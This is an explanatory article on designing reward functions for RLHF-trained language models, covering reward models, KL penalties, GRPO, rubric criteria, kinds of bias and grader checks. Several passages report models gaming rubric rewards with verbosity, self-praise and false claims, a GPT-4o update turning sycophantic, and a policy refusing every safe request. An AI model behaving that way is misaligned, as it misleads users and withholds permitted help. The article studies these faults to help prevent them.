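# Designing reward functions for language models tuned with human feedback: criteria, trade-offs and tests for bias

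## How a reward function trains a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on judgements about which responses are better. It uses a reward function, which is any procedure that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Training changes the model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. It reinforces every feature that raises the score, including those the designers did not have in mind, so a model can become more long-winded or more flattering than anyone wanted while earning a higher reward. Designing a reward function means deciding what a good response is, expressing that decision in numbers, and checking that higher numbers still go with better responses as training raises the scores.

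Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method to experiments in 2017, in which people compared short clips of Atari play and a software agent learned from their choices. Researchers then applied it to summarising text. In 2022 OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, and reused the same methods for ChatGPT with small changes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the InstructGPT pipeline in detail. That pipeline is still the easiest to learn from, although current recipes repeat and rearrange its stages.

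### From raw text to a reward model

A language model is a network with adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, developers tune these parameters so that the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation named George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training of the kind described below, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

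Supervised fine-tuning comes next. People write good responses to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and the model trains on them with the same next-token objective. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives three reasons why these demonstrations aren't enough on their own: good ones are expensive, qualities such as tone or safety rarely have a single correct response to copy, and people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

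Reinforcement learning uses two copies of the fine-tuned model. It trains one copy, called the policy, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The other copy, called the reference policy, stays frozen and is used to measure how far training has moved the policy from its starting point.

Developers then collect preferences. OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time, so the comparisons are quite noisy, and any method of turning them into scores has to allow for that.

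The reward model does the turning. It is usually another copy of the language model, with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. To fit it, developers need a link between scores and choices, and most use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(a) and r(b) for the rewards of two responses to one prompt. Then

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

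The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 73%. Fitting consists in choosing parameters that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that fitting tries to lower, is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

| r(a) − r(b) | Probability that *a* wins | Loss if the labeller chose *a* | Loss if the labeller chose *b* |
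|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The loss is largest when the reward model scores the rejected answer far above the preferred one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on the output of many models. When asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the longer answer. If a reward model scores that answer 1.5 and the shorter one 0.5, the loss is 0.31 and the next adjustment widens the gap a little. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.31 and the adjustment would be larger.

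A fitted reward model can still get more than a quarter of individual choices wrong. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, fitted reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by the other labellers. The small drop suggests that the models had learned something the labellers shared.

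### Training against the reward

In the reinforcement learning stage nobody labels anything. The policy writes responses to a fresh set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less. Left to itself this process would drift towards responses that the reward model scores highly by mistake. The usual safeguard is a charge for moving away from the reference policy, and the quantity to maximise becomes

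E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y a response, π the policy and π_ref the reference policy. E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses to them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The number β scales the penalty for this difference. If the policy makes a response ten times as probable as it was under the reference policy, the penalty reduces that response's reward by β × 2.3, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3.

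This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all responses to the prompt x add up to 1. The rest of the formula multiplies each response's probability before training by a factor that rises steeply with its reward. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a curt one with a probability of 80% before training and a reward of 0, and a careful one with a probability of 20% and a reward of 1. After training, the careful response has a probability of 40% if β = 1, 65% if β = 0.5, and 99.98% if β = 0.1. A modest difference in reward can therefore almost entirely determine the model's response when the penalty is weak (that is, when β is small).

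Real training runs only approach this solution, but it explains much of their behaviour. A response with no probability under the reference policy gets none afterwards, however high its reward, because the factor multiplies a probability of zero. In practice, too, training can reward only the responses that the policy tries. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found in controlled experiments that reinforcement learning succeeds when the base model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability.

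Rafailov and colleagues also rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the trained policy, as β · log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. Their method, direct preference optimisation, uses this expression to train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy's probabilities still define an implicit reward function, which inherits any flaws in the comparisons.

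This training had a large effect on InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3. Labellers preferred the outputs of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT's outputs 85% of the time.

OpenAI's algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs an additional network, the critic, which estimates the expected reward as a baseline for judging responses. The critic is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which uses fewer computing resources because it replaces the critic with a comparison among responses. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses (64 in that work) and the reward function scores them. The algorithm calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from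 the response's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the response, and a negative one lowers it. A KL penalty applies separately. If seven of eight responses pass a test and score 1 while the last scores 0, each pass gets an advantage of 0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. If four pass and four fail, the advantages are 1 and −1.

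Some details of this arithmetic affect behaviour independently of the reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) showed that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. In the example, the division triples the advantages of the group that split seven to one but only doubles those of the evenly split group. GRPO also averages over the tokens of each response, so a long wrong answer takes a smaller penalty per token than a short one (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). The repaired version, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation and corrects the averaging. When responses grow longer in training, the algorithm is worth checking as well as the reward.

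### Shifting and scaling a reward

Preference data determine a reward function only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt doesn't change the differences between those rewards, so the Bradley–Terry probabilities stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the trained policy stays the same too, because the constant multiplies every response's factor by the same number, and dividing by Z(x) cancels it. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the labellers' demonstrations had an average reward of zero.

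Comparing raw rewards across prompts therefore means little. An answer to a tax question that scores 5 is not necessarily better than an answer to a medical question that scores 2. Likewise, if responses to one group's questions have a lower average reward than responses to another's, the difference may be due entirely to the arbitrary constants.

Doubling every reward leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β, since exp(2r/β) = exp(r/(β/2)). In the two-response example with β = 1, the careful response would end with a probability of 65% instead of 40%. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair of responses the same way and still train different policies. The most common test of a reward model, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, cannot detect this difference.

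GRPO is an exception, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any constant that multiplies the whole reward. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) derives this result and shows that, in groups of two, only which response scored higher matters. It also shows that GRPO converges to a different policy from the one given by the exponential formula above. The exception applies only to the total reward. If the reward is the sum of an accuracy score and a politeness score, doubling the accuracy score alone still changes what the policy learns.

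### Where the number comes from, and why it is a proxy

In the objective, r can be any procedure that returns a number, not just a reward model fitted to comparisons. Four such procedures are common.

- A learned preference model can score a response to almost any prompt, but, as *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes, it can be opaque about why.
- A graded rubric is a list of criteria that a language model checks one at a time, with a reward that Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define as the weighted sum of the criterion scores.
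- A program check runs the response's code or compares its answer with a known solution, which is reliable wherever such a check exists.
- User ratings are the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that people give while using a product.

Developers often combine reward signals from several sources. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT's models this way and states that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the models' behaviour.

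All four rewards are proxies. The designers want responses that are true, useful and safe for the person who asked, but no procedure computes that, so a reward computes something that tends to accompany it. The InstructGPT labellers had not written most of the prompts they judged, so they had to guess what the user wanted. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, the labellers also put helpfulness first in the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as what they really cared about. Ouyang and colleagues accepted this difference deliberately, because they had left for later work the harder question of when a model should refuse.

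A more structured reward narrows the gap but doesn't close it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a policy trained on a rubric learns to satisfy the rubric as the training-time grader applies it, which can differ from being good at what the rubric is meant to measure. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that even when a program can verify an answer, designers must still decide what to reward and how much, since they may also care about style, consistency or length. Training can also damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure. InstructGPT, for example, got worse on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing in pretraining updates.

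A reward model is also most accurate on responses like those it was fitted to. As the policy changes, it writes responses that no labeller has compared, and with enough optimisation the reward can keep rising while quality falls. Developers therefore seldom run the pipeline only once. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams keep updating their preference data, evaluation prompts and reward models. *DeepSeekMath* tried a version of this, retraining the reward model on samples from the improved policy, mixed with 10% of older data.

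### Three things called bias

People who work on rewards use the word "bias" for three different faults, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

A reward can rely on a spurious cue, a feature that raises the reward but is not itself quality. Under Lamparth and colleagues' test, a feature is spurious if changing it, with the prompt and all other features of the response held fixed, makes no difference to the expected true quality. Length is the standard case. In the South African example, the preferred answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious in tone, and a reward model cannot learn from that comparison alone which of these earned the preference. Other comparisons may separate them, but if correct answers in the data are mostly long, they will do so poorly, and the reward model will give higher scores to longer answers.

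Label bias is a systematic gap between what the labels favour and what the designers want, and it can occur even when the reward model works perfectly. OpenAI found that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses, and concluded that a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably helped make an April 2025 update of GPT-4o sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree at the expense of accuracy). Comparisons made by an AI judge can also reflect the judge's own biases. More labels of the same kind can teach a reward model to distinguish correctness from length, but they do not correct label bias. If the people or models supplying the labels prefer flattery, training on more labels will only make the reward model reproduce that preference more exactly.

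A group gap is a difference in how well or how favourably a reward or a model treats different groups of people. A reward model might predict one group's preferences less accurately than another's, or a trained model might give worse advice to people who write in a particular dialect. Overall scores can hide these gaps. Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT learned the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers. They had selected the labellers partly for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. Even so, InstructGPT did not do significantly better than GPT-3 on the two datasets they used to measure social bias, although labellers preferred it by a wide margin.

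## Turning aims into criteria that can be scored

Designers usually start from a list of aims, such as being accurate, not flattering users, and sending people to a doctor when they need one. To turn each aim into a score, they have to choose a source of reward and, if that source is a rubric, write its criteria. The running example is an assistant that receives only the message "My baby has a fever".

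### Choosing a source for each aim

A program check is the best choice where a program can decide whether a response is correct. It takes little compute and gives the same result for the same response every time. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a rubric with one criterion and a weight of 1, so it is easy to combine with other criteria. But it covers only what it tests, so a check on the final answer to a mathematics problem gives full marks to a right answer reached by bad reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one project that used rubrics to penalise spurious steps in such reasoning. Another used program checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones, which worked better than using either alone. For the fever message, a program could measure the length of the reply or compare a dose with a table,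 but it could not check whether the advice is sound.

Where people can state an aim but no program can check it, a graded criterion is usually the better choice, mainly because designers can read and change it. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports an OpenAI experiment in which some annotators ranking replies to messages about self-harm favoured those with the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to people elsewhere. Designers can correct a rubric by adding a sentence, but correcting preference data often means relabelling it or collecting more. However, the grader can misjudge a response, and some aims are hard to express as explicit rules. Mu and colleagues give the example of writing a high-quality essay.

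A learned preference model suits aims that people can recognise but not define. It needs many comparisons, and it can pick up spurious cues and label bias from them. Gaps in the data can do as much harm as wrong labels. The first policy that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety comparisons refused every safe request in their test set, although those comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data. Only a third of the comparison sets for safe requests contained a low-ranked refusal, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers.

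User ratings are plentiful and come from the people the assistant serves, but they can favour agreeable answers, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. A parent who reads that their child's fever is nothing to worry about may well give a thumbs-up before anyone knows whether the advice was right. Ratings are therefore safer as a source of complaints to turn into criteria than as a large part of the reward.

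A reward can also combine these sources. OpenAI's safety reward added a rule-based score to a preference model's score for helpfulness. When Mu and colleagues removed the preference model's score on safety-related prompts, the policy refused slightly more safe requests.

### Four requirements for a rubric

The most detailed published procedure for writing criteria is in *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026). The paper turns Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its model Claude should behave, into a rubric that had to meet four requirements. The faulty versions below show what each requirement rules out, and the corrected versions follow the paper's examples.

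| Requirement | Faulty version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: the rubric includes the full range of behaviours that matter | Criteria for political argument, none for accuracy | Additional criteria for accuracy and clarity |
| Coherence: each criterion captures one behaviour | "The response is politically balanced" | "Develops the liberal argument" and "develops the conservative argument", with separate scores |
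| Monotonicity: a higher score always means more of the behaviour | "Tone of feedback", from too harsh (0) to too soft (4) | "Feedback is too harsh" and "feedback is too soft", each running from absent to severe |
| Judgeability: a grader can score the criterion consistently from the information it has | "Gives critical feedback", with no rule for other kinds of request | The same criterion, with a rule that a factual answer loses nothing when no feedback is called for |

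Coverage matters because training can change behaviours that no criterion represents. If designers raise the weight on political argument and nothing rewards accuracy, the policy can earn the extra reward with false arguments. Designers can still limit the number of criteria. The rubric-writing instructions in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* require each criterion to add independent information and call for removing those that barely help to tell responses apart.

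A single score for political balance is incoherent because it can give the same mark to a response that develops both sides and to one that develops neither. Designers also can't use it to adjust the two sides separately. Compound criteria are also harder to grade. OpenAI's researchers observed that language models judge whether a text has a specific feature, such as an apology, more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once. Google Research breaks complex questions about health advice into small yes/no questions, expecting more consistent verdicts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 36% of the credits that graders gave wrongly went to responses that met only part of a compound criterion.

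Each criterion needs to be monotonic because a weight multiplies its score, and so can only favour higher scores or lower ones. For example, the best feedback lies in the middle of a scale from harsh to soft. A positive weight would push the policy towards flattery, and a negative one towards cruelty. Scoring harshness and softness as separate criteria, with a negative weight on each, pushes the policy towards the middle.

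To make their criteria easier to judge, Gaebler and colleagues specified how to score each one when it doesn't apply to the conversation. They also left out behaviours that a grader can't see, such as deliberate underperformance, because one response doesn't reveal how well the model could have done. The format of the score also matters. Shan and Shao describe yes/no checklists as easy to combine but coarse, and written critiques as expressive but hard to convert into a number. Scales with a description for each level fall in between.

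### From a constitution to 329 criteria

Gaebler and colleagues gave the whole constitution to Claude Opus 4.7, which divided it among several copies of itself. Each copy listed the behaviours that its part encouraged or discouraged and wrote a criterion for each one, with a quotation from the constitution, a definition, a scale and notes for the grader. One criterion measures how far a clever argument moves the model towards breaking one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions. A response scores 0 if nobody made such an argument or if the model holds firm, even if it admits that it cannot immediately answer the argument. It scores 1 if the model wavers, for example by hinting that a stronger argument might succeed, and 2 if the model breaks the prohibition or comes close.

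The draft then went through several rounds of revision. A smaller model scored the same set of responses repeatedly, which showed where its scores were unstable. Other AI agents checked whether the scores matched the intended behaviour and reworded the criteria. Each revision was then tested on new responses to check whether the scores were consistent and whether the average score difference between responses people had preferred and those they had rejected kept the same sign. The final rubric had 329 criteria in eight families. About 60% of the criteria concerned avoiding harm or being helpful.

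The experiments used only 89 of these. Gaebler and colleagues kept a criterion if, in at least one of their four test settings, its scores varied at least as much as those of a yes/no criterion that applies to 10% of responses. They also kept every criterion whose weight they planned to change. The rule reduces the amount of grading and makes sense for estimating weights, since a criterion's importance can't be inferred from scores that never vary. It would be risky in a deployed system because it can discard a criterion that detects a rare but serious fault.

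To find starting weights, Gaebler and colleagues gave a model the constitution and several responses to a prompt and had it pick the best, then the best of the rest, and so on until it had ranked them all. They did this with three open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. The reward is a weighted sum of the 89 scores,

r(x, y) = β₁φ₁(x, y) + … + β₈₉φ₈₉(x, y),

where φ is a criterion's score and β its weight. The Plackett–Luce formula, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to rankings, links these rewards to the model's choices:

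P(*y* chosen next) = exp(r(x, y)) / sum of exp(r) over the responses that remain.

Suppose three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Under the formula, the first has a 67% chance of being ranked first. The second then has a 73% chance of ranking above the third, so the whole ranking has a probability of about 49%. Fitting works as it does for pairwise comparisons, here with about 800 rankings for each model.

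This method can carry the ranking model's preferences into the reward. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy was positive when fitted to Gemma's rankings, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Because the criteria were named, the mistake appeared as one weight with the wrong sign, which Gaebler and colleagues could correct directly. It would have been hard to see in a reward model without named criteria. They also fitted a version that barred undesirable behaviours from having positive weights and desirable ones from having negative weights, except for the two criteria for political argument.

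The fitted rewards were plausible, at least for two of the three models, Gemma and Qwen. On prompts that set helpfulness against harm, the rewards for these two agreed with established reward models about as closely as the established models agreed with one another. The rewards for GPT-OSS agreed less closely, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.45. Gaebler and colleagues caution that close agreement is not necessarily good, because the established models can reward sycophancy.

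### Rubrics for single prompts, and an earlier design

The criteria in a constitution are written before anyone has seen the prompt, so they can't include the correct answer to a particular question. Gunjal and colleagues instead had a language model write a new rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric includes criteria for using the right formula, recommending about 150 milliequivalents, and explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first.

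Their rubrics follow four principles:

- They draw on expert knowledge, ideally from human experts or from a good reference answer.
- They cover several dimensions of quality, including common or dangerous errors, which they call pitfalls.
- They mark some criteria as more important than others.
- Each criterion is self-contained, so that a grader can apply it without outside knowledge.

The second principle corresponds to coverage and the fourth is a strict form of judgeability. Gaebler and colleagues left importance out of their requirements because they estimated weights in a separate step. Gunjal and colleagues labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and in one version of the reward set the weights by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They had no equivalent of coherence, so a single criterion in the bicarbonate rubric requires the response to use the patient's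 weight, acidity, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate correctly. The grader has to decide how much credit to give a response that gets only three of the four right.

Models can be trained using rubrics written for each prompt. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the best version of this method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a grader's overall mark out of ten. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "contains correct information", did worse than prompt-specific rubrics because it missed what particular questions required. Expert knowledge also mattered. In a separate comparison on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, policies scored 35.9% when the model writing the rubrics had reference answers and 32.0% when it didn't. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%, so a good reference answer can apparently replace an expert author.

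Sycophancy and harsh feedback can occur in any conversation, so a carefully written general criterion for each can be used throughout. Specific criteria suit medical answers better, because the content of a good answer depends on the question.

In OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, published in 2024, Mu and colleagues broke a safety policy into yes/no propositions, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" and "is judgmental". Rules then sorted combinations of these into classes. When the model should refuse, a refusal without moralising was ideal, a judgmental refusal was less good, and compliance was unacceptable. The rule-based score was a weighted sum of a grader model's probabilities for the propositions and classes, and was added to the preference model's score during training. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights on artificial responses of known quality, using a loss that reached zero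 only when the total reward for each better response was at least 1 higher than for each worse one. The fit took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and the only human labels were for 518 responses used to tune the grader's instructions.

Human evaluators judged 97% of the resulting model's responses free of unsafe content, and found that it answered 97% of safe requests. A model trained on human safety comparisons scored 100% on the first measure and 85% on the second, even after OpenAI had repaired the data that led a model to refuse everything. The rules avoided much of this excess caution by penalising each unnecessary refusal during training. They depended on a policy precise enough to break into propositions, which OpenAI had for safety.

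### Criteria that need a second response

A single response cannot show whether an assistant is sycophantic, because sycophancy means changing a judgement to suit the user. Suppose a parent says of their baby's symptoms, "I'm sure it's just teething", and the assistant agrees that the baby is probably fine. The assistant may be flattering the parent, or it might have given anyone the same answer. Similarly, a low rating for a female job candidate may reflect her qualifications. It is discriminatory only if an otherwise identical man would have received a different rating.

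The first sycophancy criterion that Gaebler and colleagues generated looked for features such as praise. They replaced it because praise can be deserved, and training against it might teach a model to withhold praise without making its judgements more independent. The new criterion compares two responses:

1. The grader rewrites the prompt without the user's opinion. It keeps everything needed to answer, and copies any essay or code under discussion character for character. It removes the opinion but never reverses it, since the opposite opinion would put pressure on the model too.
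2. A fresh copy of the model, with no memory of the original conversation, answers the rewritten prompt.
3. The grader works out what the user wanted to hear and whether the original response lies closer to it than the fresh one. It scores the size of the shift from 0 to 4, where 1 is a change of emphasis, 2 a moved rating or a missing concern, and 3 a different overall verdict. Differences in warmth, wording or length don't count.

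A shift towards the user's wishes counts as sycophancy, while a shift away from them counts as "performative independence", a separate criterion included so that the policy cannot avoid a penalty by contradicting everyone. In the teething example, if only the fresh response urges the parent to call a doctor, the original has probably shifted towards the parent's opinion.

To score discrimination, the grader removes names, pronouns and other signs of identity unless they are relevant to the answer, as they can be for medical risk. In the fever message, the grader should remove the parent's name but keep the baby's age. This criterion measures how much the answer changed, not which group gained, so weighting it can discourage unequal treatment but cannot directly favour one group.

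Two answers to the same prompt can also differ by chance, so one comparison is not enough to tell chance from bias. Gaebler and colleagues therefore instruct the grader not to guess at causes, and rely on the average over many comparisons. The method requires an additional response each time, and only three of their 89 active criteria used it.

### Rewarding presence and punishing faults

Most criteria reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Few lower the reward for a fault, such as a false claim or an irrelevant digression. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* classified 12,956 criteria from 500 machine-written rubrics for medical and scientific questions. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that prohibited something or made the grader check whether a claim was true carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, which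 physicians wrote, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. The imbalance is understandable, since an author can list what a good answer contains but not every way an answer can mislead.

Such a rubric strongly rewards adding material but does little to reward checking it. In the medical experiment with a strong grader, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for fault criteria slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. Three leading models then compared the trained policy with the original. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when not given it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Responses became much longer and contained more false claims. The evidence is correlational, because nobody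 retrained the policy with more fault criteria to see whether the damage disappeared.

One experiment gives some reason to doubt that adding pitfalls to a rubric is enough. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfalls from their rubrics, the trained policy's score on HealthBench stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that language models have trouble anticipating the errors that matter when they write rubrics, so the pitfalls were too vague to have much effect. HealthBench may also be a poor test of pitfalls, since three quarters of its weight goes to criteria that reward what a response includes.

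Wording is also likely to cause trouble. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, so that a response earns reward for avoiding the error. One of their sample rubrics does this ("must not incorrectly assume…"), but the pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric describes the error itself ("Does not mention the risks"). With a positive weight, a grader that took these words literally would reward a response for leaving out the risks. Designers should word all fault criteria the same way, describing either the error or its avoidance, and check that the sign of every weight matches.

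Good fault criteria tend to come from faults seen in a model's outputs. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and verbosity among the behaviors that policies use to exploit rubrics, and all three can become criteria with negative weights. Presence criteria can also test more than whether a point appears: *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* warns against rubrics that only check "whether A is mentioned", and recommends criteria on whether the parts of an answer connect and support its conclusion.

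### Five criteria for "My baby has a fever"

A first draft of a rubric for the fever message might contain the five criteria in the middle column below. The right-hand column shows them after a test against the four requirements.

| Name | First wording | Revised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent care | Says when to seek urgent care | Says that any fever in a baby under three months needs immediate medical attention |
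| Age | Asks the baby's age | Asks the baby's age, or uses it if the parent has given it |
| Warning signs | Names warning signs | Names at least three of these: hard to wake, seizure, trouble breathing, blue lips, dehydration |
| Fluids | Advises on fluids | Advises the parent to keep offering the baby's usual feeds |
| Medicine | Advises on medicine | Says not to give fever medicine to a baby under three months unless a doctor directs it |

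The rules on urgent care and medicine for babies under three months come from Nest Health's *Kids' Fever Chart*. The chart also shows why age needs its own criterion. With a temperature above 102°F (38.9°C), a four-month-old needs a same-day call to the doctor, while a one-year-old needs close monitoring. The warning signs come from Baylor College of Medicine, which lists them among possible emergencies that parents should probably not use AI to assess. An assistant should therefore direct the parent to a doctor and not try to rule out an emergency. A paediatrician should approve the final wording, particularly on feeding, which neither source covers.

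The first version of the medicine criterion is the most dangerous of the five. It fails on monotonicity because more advice about medicine is not always better, and a response that recommends a drug for a newborn would satisfy it. The revised version rewards only safe advice. "Says when to seek urgent care" fails on coherence because it overlaps with the criterion on warning signs. A response telling the parent to go to hospital if the baby is hard to wake would meet both and earn credit twice for one sentence. Limiting the urgent-care criterion to the age rule separates them. "Names warning signs" fails on judgeability because one grader might accept a single sign and another might want five. Setting a fixed minimum solves this, and because the verdict is yes or no, listing twenty earns no extra reward. The age criterion was nearly right, but without its second clause it would penalise a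 sensible reply to a parent who had already said the baby was eight weeks old.

Even after revision, the five criteria differ greatly in importance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that under a plain weighted sum, a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. Here, a response could make up for omitting urgent care by covering fluids and warning signs.

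The five criteria also miss some faults, because they only reward a reply for what it includes. A reply could meet all five and still give a wrong dose for an older baby, put the urgent advice after a page of general information, or open by assuring the parent that fevers are usually harmless. A designer would want to add at least two criteria that penalize faults, one for any false medical statement and one for reassurance offered before the assistant knows the baby's age.

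## Choosing a grader and checking its verdicts

The language model that grades responses against a rubric can make mistakes, and these directly affect the reward. Designers therefore need to know before training how often it errs and in which direction.

A grader can make two kinds of error on a yes/no criterion. A false positive gives credit for a criterion that the response doesn't meet, and a false negative withholds credit for one that it does. For example, the warning-signs criterion for the fever message requires at least three signs. A grader makes a false positive if it passes a reply that names only seizures and blue lips, and a false negative if it fails a reply for saying "fits" instead of "seizure".

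### Measuring a grader before training

The basic check is to sample the grader's verdicts, have people judge the same criteria without seeing them, and compare. *ShellBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday tasks, did this for 290 verdicts. For 278 of them the annotators settled on an answer:

| | Grader: met | Grader: not met |
|---|---|---|
| People: met | 186 | 16 |
| People: not met | 12 | 64 |

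The grader agreed with people on 250 of 278 verdicts, or 90%. It wrongly passed 12 of the 76 criteria that people failed, a false-positive rate of 16%, and wrongly failed 16 of the 202 that people passed, a false-negative rate of 8%. Overall agreement doesn't show this difference, and it also depends on how many criteria the responses meet. A grader that always answers "met" is useless, but it agrees with people 90% of the time if the responses meet 90% of the criteria. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of met criteria that the grader passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails. The grader that always answers "met" scores 50%, and the one in the table scores 88%.

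Strong models do well on this measure. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 human-labelled verdicts on long research reports and coding sessions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best grader for reports, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 was the best for coding, with 89.4%. Human annotators averaged 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding against the final labels. Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model, scored 51.6% on reports, barely better than guessing.

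These averages are a poor guide to how well a grader handles difficult criteria. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separated easy criteria, on which four models agreed, from hard ones, on which they kept disagreeing. The balanced accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fell from 90% on the easy set to 76% on the hard set, and GPT-4o's fell from 84% to 56%. The hard scores are approximate, because other models supplied the reference answers and human annotators agreed with 85% of a sample. Even so, a designer should test a grader on the project's own criteria instead of choosing one from a leaderboard.

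A grader's performance also depends on how the designer uses it. When Pan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the criteria at once and asked for verdicts without reasoning, it scored 63%. With one criterion per call and written reasoning before each verdict, it scored 82%. Separate calls cost more, and the benefit depends on the task. Peng and colleagues found that putting four or five criteria in one call lowered every grader's score on coding sessions, often by more than ten points, but made little difference on reports. Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts also helped, with most of the gain coming from the first three to five votes. Voting can correct random errors, but not errors that the grader makes every time.

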